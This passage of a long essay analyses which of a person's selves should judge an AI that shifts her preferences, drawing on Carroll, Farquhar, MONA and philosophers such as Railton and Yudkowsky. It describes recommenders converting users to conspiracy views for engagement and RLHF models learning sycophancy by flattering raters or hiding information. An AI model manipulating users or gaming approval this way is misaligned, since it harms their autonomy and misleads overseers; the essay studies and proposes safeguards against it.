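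−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2),

while leaving him alone yields 10H. Conversion comes out ahead once H exceeds 20/9, or about 2.2, so it is the best policy for any run longer than two steps. Even if natural Bob exaggerated and scored the first exposure at −10,000, conversion would win in any run of 113 steps or more.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible selves, whom a particular action permanently changes from one to the other. Suppose that the influenced self can reach a higher long-run average score per step than the original self can under any policy that leaves her unchanged. Then the real-time objective gives the system an incentive to influence her if it plans far enough ahead. Any loss in score from making the change occurs only once, so its share of the average shrinks towards zero as the system plans further ahead.

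Making the system plan only a step or two ahead would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, clickbait gets a better response from a user at first but later leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead always chooses the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may learn to avoid it. They report that this was partly why YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

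### Scoring everything by the final self

The purer version of the view gives the whole decision to the last self. If θ_H is the person's cognitive state at the end, the AI maximises the expected value of

R_θ_H(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ_H(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

This view is the final-reward objective. It is appealing because people generally refine their wants and judgments over time, so they should be best able to judge a stretch of life by looking back on it. For Bob, it removes even the short delay that protected him under the real-time objective. The following totals compare leaving him alone with showing him conspiracy content at every step.

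| Steps | Real-time: leave alone | Real-time: convert | Final self: leave alone | Final self: convert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

A single exposure makes Bob a conspiracy theorist before he scores it, so he gives it 100. Natural Bob's score of −100 is left out of the sum because natural Bob no longer exists when the exposure is scored.

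In some of the earlier examples, the final self's judgment is a better guide than the initial self's because the AI's influence makes the person miserable. The man whom the AI frightened into drinking more water ends up scoring his situation at −5, compared with −1 if the AI had left him alone, so a system that relies on the final self's scores has no reason to frighten him. It would presumably leave Derek alone too, since the unhappy poet he would become gives his life a bad score.

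The later self is a much less useful guide when the influence has made that self easy to please. In one example, both of a man's possible selves want the AI to do nothing, but his influenced self gives higher scores to everything. Even over one step, the final-reward objective favours influencing him, because his influenced self scores the influence at 20, while his uninfluenced self scores inaction at 5. The system therefore chooses the self who gives higher scores, even though that self would have told it not to influence him.

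Under the nudge test, a policymaker chooses a nudge on other grounds and then checks whether people would approve of it, whereas an AI with the final-reward objective searches all its possible actions for those that produce the most approval. If Mary would be happy with either health plan, the test leaves the choice open. The AI picks the plan that, together with any reassurance it gives her along the way, leaves her happiest with what it did.

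### Approval after the fact in AI training

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, resembled this objective. People compare a model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they preferred. The raters judge each response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Unless developers take special measures, the model may therefore learn to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear.

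One weakness of the comparison is that reading one answer is unlikely to change a rater's core preferences the way parenthood might. It can change her mood or beliefs, which the model includes in her cognitive state, but hiding a mistake from her is closer to ordinary deception than to making her a different person. The parallel with Bob would be much closer if a company trained a companion chatbot on how satisfied its users felt after months of conversation, as in Alice's story.

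Training has also changed since the argument appeared. Villiger's 2026 paper still lists human feedback among the techniques that infer what people prefer, but developers now also train models heavily on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests, where flattery can't raise the score. The argument still applies wherever the score depends on a person's later approval, and it is hard to see what else could be used to score how well an assistant comforted Alice.

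### What Alice has learned

If the later self decides, the assistant should order the burger. It also did nothing wrong by soothing Alice, because her later self approves of how it treated her. The ideal conditions of the nudge test would change these conclusions only if the soothing had left her with false beliefs about her diet. If she knows the risks and no longer minds them, more evidence and more time to reflect may well not change her answer.

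But Paul's argument gives little support to this Alice's later judgment. She had eaten fast food before, so the only new thing she has learned is what it is like to eat it without guilt, which is much less than a parent learns. She also has not learned what her life would have been like if the assistant had kept encouraging her, as she had asked. She might have been glad in that life too, in which case both assistants would pass the nudge test. The final-reward objective breaks the tie in favour of soothing because soothing produced more satisfaction in training, but that is a poor reason to think soothing was better for a woman with health problems.

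The case for letting the later self decide is strongest for the dinner order itself. Alice is a competent adult, it is her dinner, and she will live with the consequences, so there are good reasons to let her have it. But these reasons don't give her the authority to approve, on her earlier self's behalf, of what the assistant did before her preferences changed.

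## The view that the self without AI influence decides

Alice might have stopped worrying about her diet without her assistant's help. Resolutions fade, and people's tastes change with age, illness, work and friends. An assistant that keeps serving her original preferences ignores such changes, while one that serves her final preferences benefits from a change it caused. The natural compromise is to judge the assistant by what she would have come to want without its influence.

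Courts reason in a similar way when they award damages. If a driver crushes a young pianist's hand, the judge considers the career she would probably have had, which may be far better than the one she had on the day of the accident. The driver doesn't owe her less if she has since lowered her ambitions and is content to teach beginners.

This reasoning works in cases that were difficult for the other two views. If Charlie would have come to doubt his unhealthy patterns of thought without his therapy chatbot's influence, the chatbot must be judged by the preferences of the Charlie who doubts them. Influenced Bob's preferences do not count, however pleased he is with the system, because he would not have existed without it.

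### Influence as a departure from doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues make the idea exact by starting from a policy of doing nothing. Under that policy a person passes through a series of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Chance plays a part, so the model gives a probability for each possible series. A policy π influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | do nothing)

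On this definition, a system can influence someone by locking in the preferences he already has. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system. He would return to his natural state if the system did nothing, so it influences him if it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, even though his preferences never change. Conversely, a person can change greatly without any influence from the AI, provided she was just as likely to change that way without it.

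The definition also covers influence without a motive. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. It gains nothing by changing its users, but if its random behaviour happens to change them, that counts as influence. Farquhar and colleagues' narrower notion of an incentive would not cover this case, because no causal path runs from the action through the users' preferences to the reward.

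Experimenters who study influence on real people also need a comparison, and they rarely choose one in which nothing happens. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and four with a control chatbot. Their judgments moved in the intended direction and had moved further two weeks later, while the control conversations did not change their judgments. Over such a short time, the person without the influence was much the same as the person before it, so it would hardly matter which of the two judged the chatbot. The choice matters more over longer periods, or when someone is changing quickly anyway.

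This view needs a baseline to represent the self without AI influence, and studies have used different ones. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had its control group chat with an AI about travel, partly because half of its topics were about how people deal with chatbots, and just talking to one might change people's views on those topics. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared a conversation with an AI to reading a fixed text that an AI had written. Someone who reads that text avoids the conversation's influence but is still exposed to AI influence. It is a further question whether any baseline is the right one or all are arbitrary.

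### Scoring by the preferences she would have had

Carroll and colleagues turn the view into a scoring rule called the natural-shifts objective. At each step *t*, the designer works out how likely each cognitive state would be by then if the AI had done nothing. The step's score is the average of what those possible selves would give it, weighted by their probabilities. The AI maximises the expected total over all steps of

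Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | do nothing) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

If Bob starts in his natural state, natural Bob scores every step, and the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, influenced Bob scores the first step, because that is who Bob is when the interaction begins. Natural Bob scores the later steps, because that is who Bob would have become without the system's influence. Over three steps, the best policy is to show the content once and then stop, for a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. Under the initial-reward objective, the system would have shown it to him at every step.

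Usually nobody can be sure how a person would have changed without AI influence. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Alice would have stopped caring about her diet by now. The Alice who still cares scores a fast-food order at −10, and the Alice who has stopped caring scores it at 10. The weighted score is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4, so the assistant refuses. If the chance were 60 per cent, the score would be 2 and the assistant would order. The "self without AI influence" is therefore often several possible selves, and averaging their scores assumes, as adding Bob's did, that different selves' scores measure the same thing.

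The rule still goes wrong in some familiar cases, where the self that judges the system never experienced its effects. Left alone, Derek would have stayed an ambitious man who wrote no poetry, so that ambitious Derek scores every step, and the assistant keeps encouraging his ambition for as long as it runs. Whenever a person would not have changed on their own, the natural-shifts objective is the same as the initial-reward objective and has the same faults. The rule fails in a similar way in the clickbait example. A reader who sees only ordinary news never becomes disillusioned and, still trusting, gives clickbait a high score, so the system keeps serving it to the actual reader, who has lost patience with it.

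Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter variant, which permits only policies that leave the probability of every series of cognitive states as it would have been without the AI's influence. Among those, the AI picks the policy that scores best by the real-time objective, where each self scores the steps she lives through. The constraint stops the AI from raising that score by changing people. Their analysis of five examples gives the best policies below. The clickbait result applies to runs of fewer than three steps.

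| Example | Natural-shifts objective | Strict variant |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, starting in his natural state | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Derek | Keep encouraging him to write | Leave him alone |
| Reader offered clickbait | Always show clickbait | Show ordinary news |
| Diana, tired on her couch | Leave her alone | Leave her alone |
| Man who drinks too little water | Frighten him into aiming for three units | Leave him alone |

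The strict variant avoids every bad result in the middle column, mostly because it has the AI do nothing. Carroll and colleagues admit that it may be too conservative to be practical. It is even stricter if we take the definition of a cognitive state literally, since that includes a person's beliefs. An assistant that corrected a user's mistake about her medication could break the rule if the correction changed how she evaluated the assistant's later help.

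Under both versions, an AI also forgoes helping people become better than they would have been unaided, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an AI tutor teaches a pupil who would otherwise have gone on disliking mathematics. Under the natural-shifts objective, the lessons are scored by the preferences she would have had without the tutor, even after she has begun to enjoy them. Under the strict variant, the tutor may not bring about that enjoyment at all.

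### Cutting the path through preferences

A designer can also keep a system's goal but stop rewarding the system for reaching it by changing people's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" when it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Preferences fit this description. Few people would want to specify which tastes and political views a recommender should give its users, and it may be wrong to rank those tastes and views at all.

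Farquhar and colleagues call their method a path-specific objective. In ordinary training, the system predicts how an action will affect everything, including preferences, and adds up the reward that follows. They instead divide the world into a delicate part, Z, which here includes the user's preferences, and the rest, S. The system predicts the effect of its action on S as usual, but calculates the reward using the values Z would have had under a default action. If an action would increase the reward only by changing what a user wants, the calculation excludes that increase because it uses the preferences she would have had under the default action.

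The substitute values must not depend on the system's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain them. The most principled is to choose a trustworthy default policy and simulate how people's preferences would develop under it. If nobody can simulate that well enough, designers can assume a rule for how preferences usually drift, or hold preferences fixed at their present values, as in a frozen preference model. Experiments alone cannot determine these path-specific effects over more than one step, so the method needs a simulator or further assumptions about cause and effect.

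A small example shows what the objective does. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gets it there too late to earn much reward. A person is standing on the short route, next to a river, and the agent can push him into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, and the run ends | Reward 1, and the run ends |
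| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the run ends |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person off the path into the river and takes the short way, for a reward of 10. If the designer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent's calculation holds it fixed, so he blocks the short way whatever the agent does. The agent then gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long way, for a reward of 1. A designer could get the same result here with a penalty of 11 for pushing, which would reduce the ordinary plan's reward to −1. But that works only because everyone knows what is wrong with pushing people into rivers, and nobody has a comparable set of penalties for changing people's tastes.

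Farquhar and colleagues then give the agent a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes the agent barges by accident, and since the person is then in the water, the agent takes the short way. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after the designer's penalty for barging. The researchers regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to what has happened without having tried to cause it.

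Restarting the comparison at every decision is less attractive for preferences. A recommender that accidentally changed Bob's preferences could take the changed preferences as its new baseline and serve him accordingly. Over a long series of decisions, small accidental changes could add up to a large one, because each would become part of the next baseline. The natural-shifts objective avoids this by running the comparison from the beginning of the interaction, so it continues to score each step by the preferences Bob would have had without the recommender's influence.

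### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender, adapted from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more loyal to the platform, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever the recommender showed them. Every so often, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to try to influence loyalty, on the assumption that a platform may win people's loyalty by serving them well.

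They tried all three kinds of substitute. The default policy recommended articles at random, the assumed drift slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step, and the fixed version used users' starting preferences. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the random default marginally ahead. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

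The drift continued, however. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because users in this simulation come to like what they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. Preferences in this simulation are therefore not stable enough for the method to be safe. If the content that interests a person most would also radicalise him, an accurate recommender can radicalise him just by showing him that content.

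The random recommender also complicates the comparison. It stands in for a world without influence, yet it changes people too.

### A penalty for pushing people off course

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried penalising influence directly. Their ideal of natural change was how a user's preferences would develop if she knew everything, had access to all content and the capacity to process it, and had full control over how her preferences changed. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so they substituted a random recommender, which at least does not choose content to serve a goal.

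A person scrolling through random videos is neither all-knowing nor in control of much, so what she would come to want is a poor guide to what an all-knowing version of her would want. The experiment tests the more modest standard of how people would have changed if the recommender had not selected content for them.

Carroll and colleagues measured how far a recommender pushes people from that path using the items each user chose. They calculated the items' value under the preferences she had at the time, then subtracted their value under the preferences she would have had with the random recommender. The distance is zero if the items have the same value under both sets of preferences, even if the two sets differ on many other things.

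All the users were simulated, since nobody can look up a real person's true preferences. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and all users' preferences started near 130 degrees. Users tended to adopt preferences that seemed convenient given the content they expected to see. They clicked more predictably when their preferences were in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement did this, and gathered most users in one spot. A recommender optimised for short-term engagement did it less. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

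The researchers then trained recommenders on an equally weighted sum of three scores for the chosen items. The scores were based on the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have had with random recommendations. The results below are averages over 1,000 simulated users.

| Preferences that score the chosen items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long-term, penalty |
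|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender did best by the preferences its users ended up with and worst by the other two standards. On average, its users chose things they would have valued at slightly below zero if they had received random recommendations instead. Subtracting the bottom row from the top gives a distance of 8.58 for this recommender and 0.71 for the penalised version. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it a significant loss.

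The penalised recommender did well on scores that it was trained to raise, so the table shows that the penalty works but doesn't show that the standard behind it is right. More usefully, the researchers didn't need to know how users really changed. They trained a model only on records of what people had seen and chosen, then used it to train another penalised recommender. Against the true simulated preferences, that recommender scored 4.43 in the bottom row, nearly as well as the original. The researchers admit that they built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real users are more complicated.

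### After 2022

Ashton and Franklin (2022) replied to both of that year's methods in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. One of them, they write, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that slowly gave him the taste would be influencing him, but it would also be doing him a favour. Judged by the preferences he would have without that influence, it would only be showing him recipes he doesn't want.

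Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that the system has to find out which changes a person wants. It could ask permission before recommending something likely to change her, much as film classification warns viewers. They concede that a system might evade this safeguard by first changing what she wants to want. Their objection is serious for the view because the man without the influence already wishes to like mushrooms. A defender could count that wish, but the no-influence self would then approve of influence, and the defender would have to give up the strict variant.

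A later training method doesn't require anyone to work out what the user would have wanted without the AI's influence. *MONA* (2025) describes agents that optimise only one step ahead, using an immediate reward and an approval score for the action. It applies the same causal criterion as Farquhar and colleagues and proves that such an agent, when choosing an action, has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent would therefore gain nothing by spending weeks making a user more receptive in order to collect more reward later. But it still has an incentive to control the approval it gets for the present step, so if the user gives that approval, flattery can still raise the score. Harmful side effects also remain possible.

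Kanwal and Tran keep the comparison but relax the ban. They allow a system some influence, up to a budget. Let π₀ be the baseline policy and *d* a measure of the distance between two sets of preferences. At each step, the influence is

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]),

the distance between the average preferences expected under the system's policy and under the baseline. The sum of Δ(t) over the whole run must not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a cap δ_max. The baseline can vary with the setting. It may be minimal intervention in one case, while for an educational system it may be a human tutor, which would spare the AI tutor from the charge of having taught somebody something.

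Because the budget adds up the distance at every step, a lasting change keeps using it up after the influence has ended. If a tutor causes a lasting shift of 0.1 in a pupil's preferences, a budget of 1 is gone after ten steps, and the tutor can stay within it over a longer run only by reversing the shift. Comparing averages also hides influence that pulls in opposite directions. A system equally likely to push a user to the political left or right by the same amount could register as having no influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the full set of probabilities.

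Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention helps to restrain manipulation but is inadequate where people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. If an AI helped a man stop drinking, the self who would have drunk more heavily every year without it is not obviously the right judge of that AI.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act uses a similar comparison. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so causes them to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken". The ban also requires that the decision cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

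The article makes the counterfactual only one of several conditions, so influence alone is not an offence. It also concerns decisions rather than preferences, and the natural comparison is with what the person would decide without the manipulative technique, perhaps while still using the AI. The article is therefore much more permissive than the strict variant. An honest tutor can change a pupil's whole outlook without coming close to breaching it. But it might not cover Alice's assistant either. If she knows the risks of her diet as well as she ever did, a lawyer would struggle to show that the assistant's soothing impaired her ability to make an informed decision, even if it harmed her health.

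### Alice without her assistant

The verdict on Alice depends on how she would have eaten if the assistant had done nothing, which the story leaves out. If she would have kept to her resolution, the Alice without AI influence would condemn both the soothing and the fast-food order, so the assistant should have done neither. Her later contentment doesn't justify what the assistant did, because the assistant produced that contentment. This is the view at its best, and it reaches the result without treating her first instruction as permanently binding.

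But many people give up on diets. If Alice would have lapsed within a month anyway, the lapsed Alice scores most of the later steps, and she may well want the burger. She might still object to the assistant soothing her if she would otherwise have kept feeling guilty and wishing she ate better. If her guilt would also have faded, the complaint against the assistant nearly disappears. Its maker could defend it with figures on how quickly people in her position usually lose interest in eating better.

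That defence doesn't account for what Alice asked for. She wanted help because she didn't trust herself to manage alone, so she was trying not to become the person she would have been without it. Steady encouragement to eat well is also influence, and under the strict variant the assistant could not give it if it would sustain a commitment she would otherwise have lost. Under the natural-shifts objective, the assistant would have to stop encouraging her when she most needed it, at about the point where she would have given up without help.

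## The view that a better-informed self decides

Any of the Alices considered so far could be mistaken. The one who asked for help may have picked a fad diet that would make her illness worse. The contented one may underestimate the harm fast food is doing to her, and the one who never had an assistant may have formed her habits without thinking about them. If Alice would want something else once she knew the facts, it seems odd to let a self who doesn't know them decide. So perhaps the assistant should go by what she would want for herself if she had full information and reasoned clearly.

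Philosophers developed this idea as a theory of what is good for a person, long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt among its supporters. He gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart. The marriage wouldn't benefit her because the two are incompatible and it would fail, but she doesn't know this.

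### Lonnie's milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, which tourists often don't realize, and milk would make it worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus knows that clear fluids would help and how distasteful Lonnie would find them. After considering both, he may want Lonnie to want the fluids.

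Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he found himself in Lonnie's place. He doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because the two are in different situations. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, since he already has all of it, while Lonnie would benefit from more. For Railton, the answer reveals what is good for Lonnie, but what makes it good is facts about Lonnie, including his dehydration, his tastes and the tastes he could acquire.

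The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that desires determine what is good should want to improve the desires first. People charge a watch's battery because the watch might otherwise show the wrong time. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Sobel replies that information lets a person understand what she is choosing. Similarly, someone testing which ice cream a person likes best may have her cleanse her palate between flavours without thinking that the test should favour any of them. Sobel's reply gives a good reason to tell Alice what a diet would do to her, but not to change her tastes.

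The view can also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, although the two had the same figures. If the conspiracy theories are false, a fully informed Bob wouldn't believe them and presumably wouldn't want a system to feed them to him. A fully informed Diana would know exactly how a workout feels when she is tired, and might still want the nudge.

### Fred's diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to a superintelligent AI acting for all of humanity. Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

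On this proposal, the AI would first work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Knowing more and thinking faster are close to what Railton gives Lonnie-Plus, but becoming the people we wish we were goes further. For example, Fred might decide to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. But Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would ask what Fred would want if he hated less, and would conclude that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The same provision would help the man who dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them.

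A person's answer is less connected to her the more she has to change before giving it. Yudkowsky calls this distance, and measures it by how hard it would be to explain the answer to her present self. Fred would agree about box B as soon as he heard where the diamond was. But if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is how to program one, he would need years of education before he could answer. By then he might have rejected many of his people's beliefs, and different possible versions of him would probably write different programs.

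Yudkowsky would therefore listen more readily to distant selves' objections than to their recommendations. If our remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may be a reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but it is a poor reason to fill our lives with them. Later in the essay, he doubts that this rule belongs in the AI's starting design.

He is stricter about what people may do to each other. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people are bad at predicting what others would want and too ready to interfere for others' own good. He doesn't simply extend this rule to powerful AI. In his view, a genie that warned Fred that his wish was deadly and then granted it would not have helped him.

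### Knowing every life from the inside

An adviser who compares whole lives needs to know what each would be like to live. Sobel argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single point of view could contain this knowledge. The writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism* as a series of options. An adviser who hasn't lived a life lacks first-hand knowledge of it. If she lives them all in turn and remembers them, the memories affect how she experiences the later ones, so she can't learn what a sheltered life is like for someone who has known nothing else. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge the same life differently at different stages, and there is no obvious way to decide which judgment to follow.

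The philosopher Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer one. Norlin thinks this makes the adviser hard to imagine, but doesn't prove that she is impossible.

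Transformative experiences make the problem worse. If Paul is right about parenthood, acquiring the information also changes the person who has to assess it. Railton saw that informing someone might change the desires he wanted to discover, and compared this to surveys that affect the preferences they measure. The comparison works well enough for Lonnie, but a child-free woman may have no settled preference about parenthood as parents know it, and the experience that informs her may create one.

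The obvious reply is to require less of the adviser. Norlin suggests that the adviser might know only what the actual person is capable of knowing. Gwern argues that Sobel's case works only if the judge must never err, a standard that no way of judging lives could meet. Gwern also cites a thesis by Anton Tupa, who doubts that assessing a life requires adopting its viewpoint. A reader of Gwern's essay proposes that if some informed versions of a person prefer one life and others prefer another, neither life is better for her.

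These replies successfully defend the view for ordinary decisions, since Lonnie-Plus can know about dehydration without having lived as a monk. They are less helpful when an AI could turn someone into either of two people, each of whom would prefer her own life if she were informed. An adviser who calls the two lives incomparable may be right, but the AI must still choose how to act.

### Why anyone should listen to her

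Rosati also asks why a person should care what such an adviser wants. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and has no feeling for how this hurts them. To understand their discomfort, her adviser must have empathy that she lacks. She may then care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

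Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's motivations include her ideals. If the tactless friend wishes she were kinder, her adviser can appeal to that wish, but if she doesn't, Rosati's objection still applies.

Railton's wording helps with the chocolate example. The adviser knows that the actual person would hate the pie, so his own liking for it gives him no reason to recommend it. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable abroad and about to turn on the radio, unaware of a music festival near his apartment. Full information might make an ideal David love music, but Zhuang doubts that this gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, a reason to go. If David would be bored, however, the adviser knows that too and can tell him to stay in. The case is harder if the festival would turn David into a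 music lover, because the benefit then depends on changing him.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, asks how the better-informed adviser is supposed to allow for the differences between himself and his actual self. An adviser who wants leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self may just be perverse. Stipulating that he is benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what the theory was meant to explain.

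Shemmer therefore requires that the adviser be able to justify the advice to the actual person, or at least to somebody they have reason to trust. The adviser can justify telling the person not to drink from a glass by explaining that it contains petrol, not gin. But suppose the adviser has converted to a religion that the evidence permitted him to accept but did not require him to. He may now want his actual self to convert too, but he has no argument that would make converting reasonable.

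The test also excludes some harmless advice. Under it, an adviser who has tried vanilla and prefers it can't justify recommending it to someone who has only ever eaten chocolate, because his preference came from the taste and not from a reason connected to that person's existing goals. Shemmer concludes that the most coherent version of Railton's theory conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being. This conflict matters less if the question is when an AI may override someone, because an assistant can suggest vanilla without claiming that a better-informed version of its user would choose it.

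### Which self to inform

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution. When someone is still discovering what she likes, holds false beliefs, or would change her mind if she thought harder, the AI can aim at what she would want after learning or reflecting. But values can also drift, or change because a person takes up a new way of life or adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment. In these cases the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones, so we can't choose between them by asking which are better informed.

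Railton leaves the same gap. In a footnote, he defines what is good for a person at a particular time and sets aside the issues raised by changing interests. Lonnie-Plus starts from Lonnie's present tastes and the tastes he could acquire, so an AI that altered those tastes could alter Lonnie-Plus's advice. Fully informed versions of Alice at the start and at the end might agree on every fact but still disagree about the burger.

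Railton offers a possible answer, although he was addressing a different worry, about whether ideal advisers would have definite desires at all. As people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to become more alike too, so the full set of a person's beliefs might largely determine her desires. The two advisers would then mostly agree. Railton admits that this depends on some big assumptions. If Alice knows the risks as well as she ever did but has stopped minding them, her case is a reason to doubt that beliefs determine desires this closely.

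### One privileged set of scores

In the dynamic-reward model, this view picks out one cognitive state, θ*, as the correct one to judge by. The AI maximises the expected value of

R_θ*(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ*(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged-reward objective, and cite coherent extrapolated volition and methods that correct for cognitive biases as similar proposals. They see nothing wrong with it if the designer chooses a θ* that leads to good behaviour. But the formula doesn't help her choose one. If she privileges natural Bob, the system leaves him alone, and if she privileges influenced Bob, it converts him.

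A fully informed Bob isn't among the candidates, because nothing the system can do would produce him. The designer would have to add him and make up his scores. Researchers faced a similar problem in the 2022 recommender experiment, where they had to replace the all-knowing user they had in mind with random recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues add that the AI can serve θ* by turning the actual person into someone who disagrees with θ*. This happens if the designer privileges Derek's ambition to be a poet. An informed Derek would presumably foresee his misery and score poetry lower. But the model's scores can't depend on how he feels about writing, so if poetry scored low, the assistant would have no reason to support him even if he turned out to love it.

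### Alice with all the facts

If the soothing convinced Alice that her diet was harmless, she is content because of a false belief, and on this view, the assistant acted wrongly. If she knows the risks, the answer depends on whether we imagine informing the Alice who asked for help or the later Alice. The Alice who asked for help would learn how pleasant it is to eat without guilt, but also exactly what the food would do to her. Since she cares about her health, she would probably still want the encouragement. The later Alice might consider the same facts and prefer to keep eating as she does.

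Full information would also include why the assistant learned to soothe her, which neither the earlier nor the later Alice is likely to know. The later Alice might not care, or she might question her change of heart. The assistant can tell her this, along with whatever she doesn't know about her diet, without surveying every life she could lead. If she listens and still wants the burger, the assistant may have other grounds for refusing, such as her original instruction. But it shouldn't claim to refuse on behalf of a better-informed Alice when the actual Alice has just heard the facts and disagreed.

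## The view that every self counts

Each view so far lets only one of Alice's selves judge the assistant and leaves out others with a fair claim to be heard. Countries and families make decisions for members who disagree, and perhaps a person can do the same for selves who disagree.

The simplest way to count every self is to ask the person both before and after her preferences change. Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges requires only that people approve afterwards, and Pettigrew shows the problem with this using a case adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, while a child conceived in three months would face no such risk. If she goes ahead now, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one, so she will be glad she didn't wait.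 That is plainly a bad reason not to wait. Deborah would say so today, which suggests that a nudge should need her approval beforehand as well.

### Why asking twice is not enough

In Pettigrew's case Unhappy Parent, a man is deciding whether to adopt a child. He values the two possible lives as follows.

| Which self evaluates | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
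| Later, if he doesn't adopt | 120 | 128 |
| Later, if he adopts | 8 | 12 |

He would welcome a nudge towards adoption beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. If he didn't adopt, he would slightly regret it. Yet if he adopted, he would value his life at 12 while living it, instead of 120. Pettigrew thinks he would do better to stay child-free and put up with the regret.

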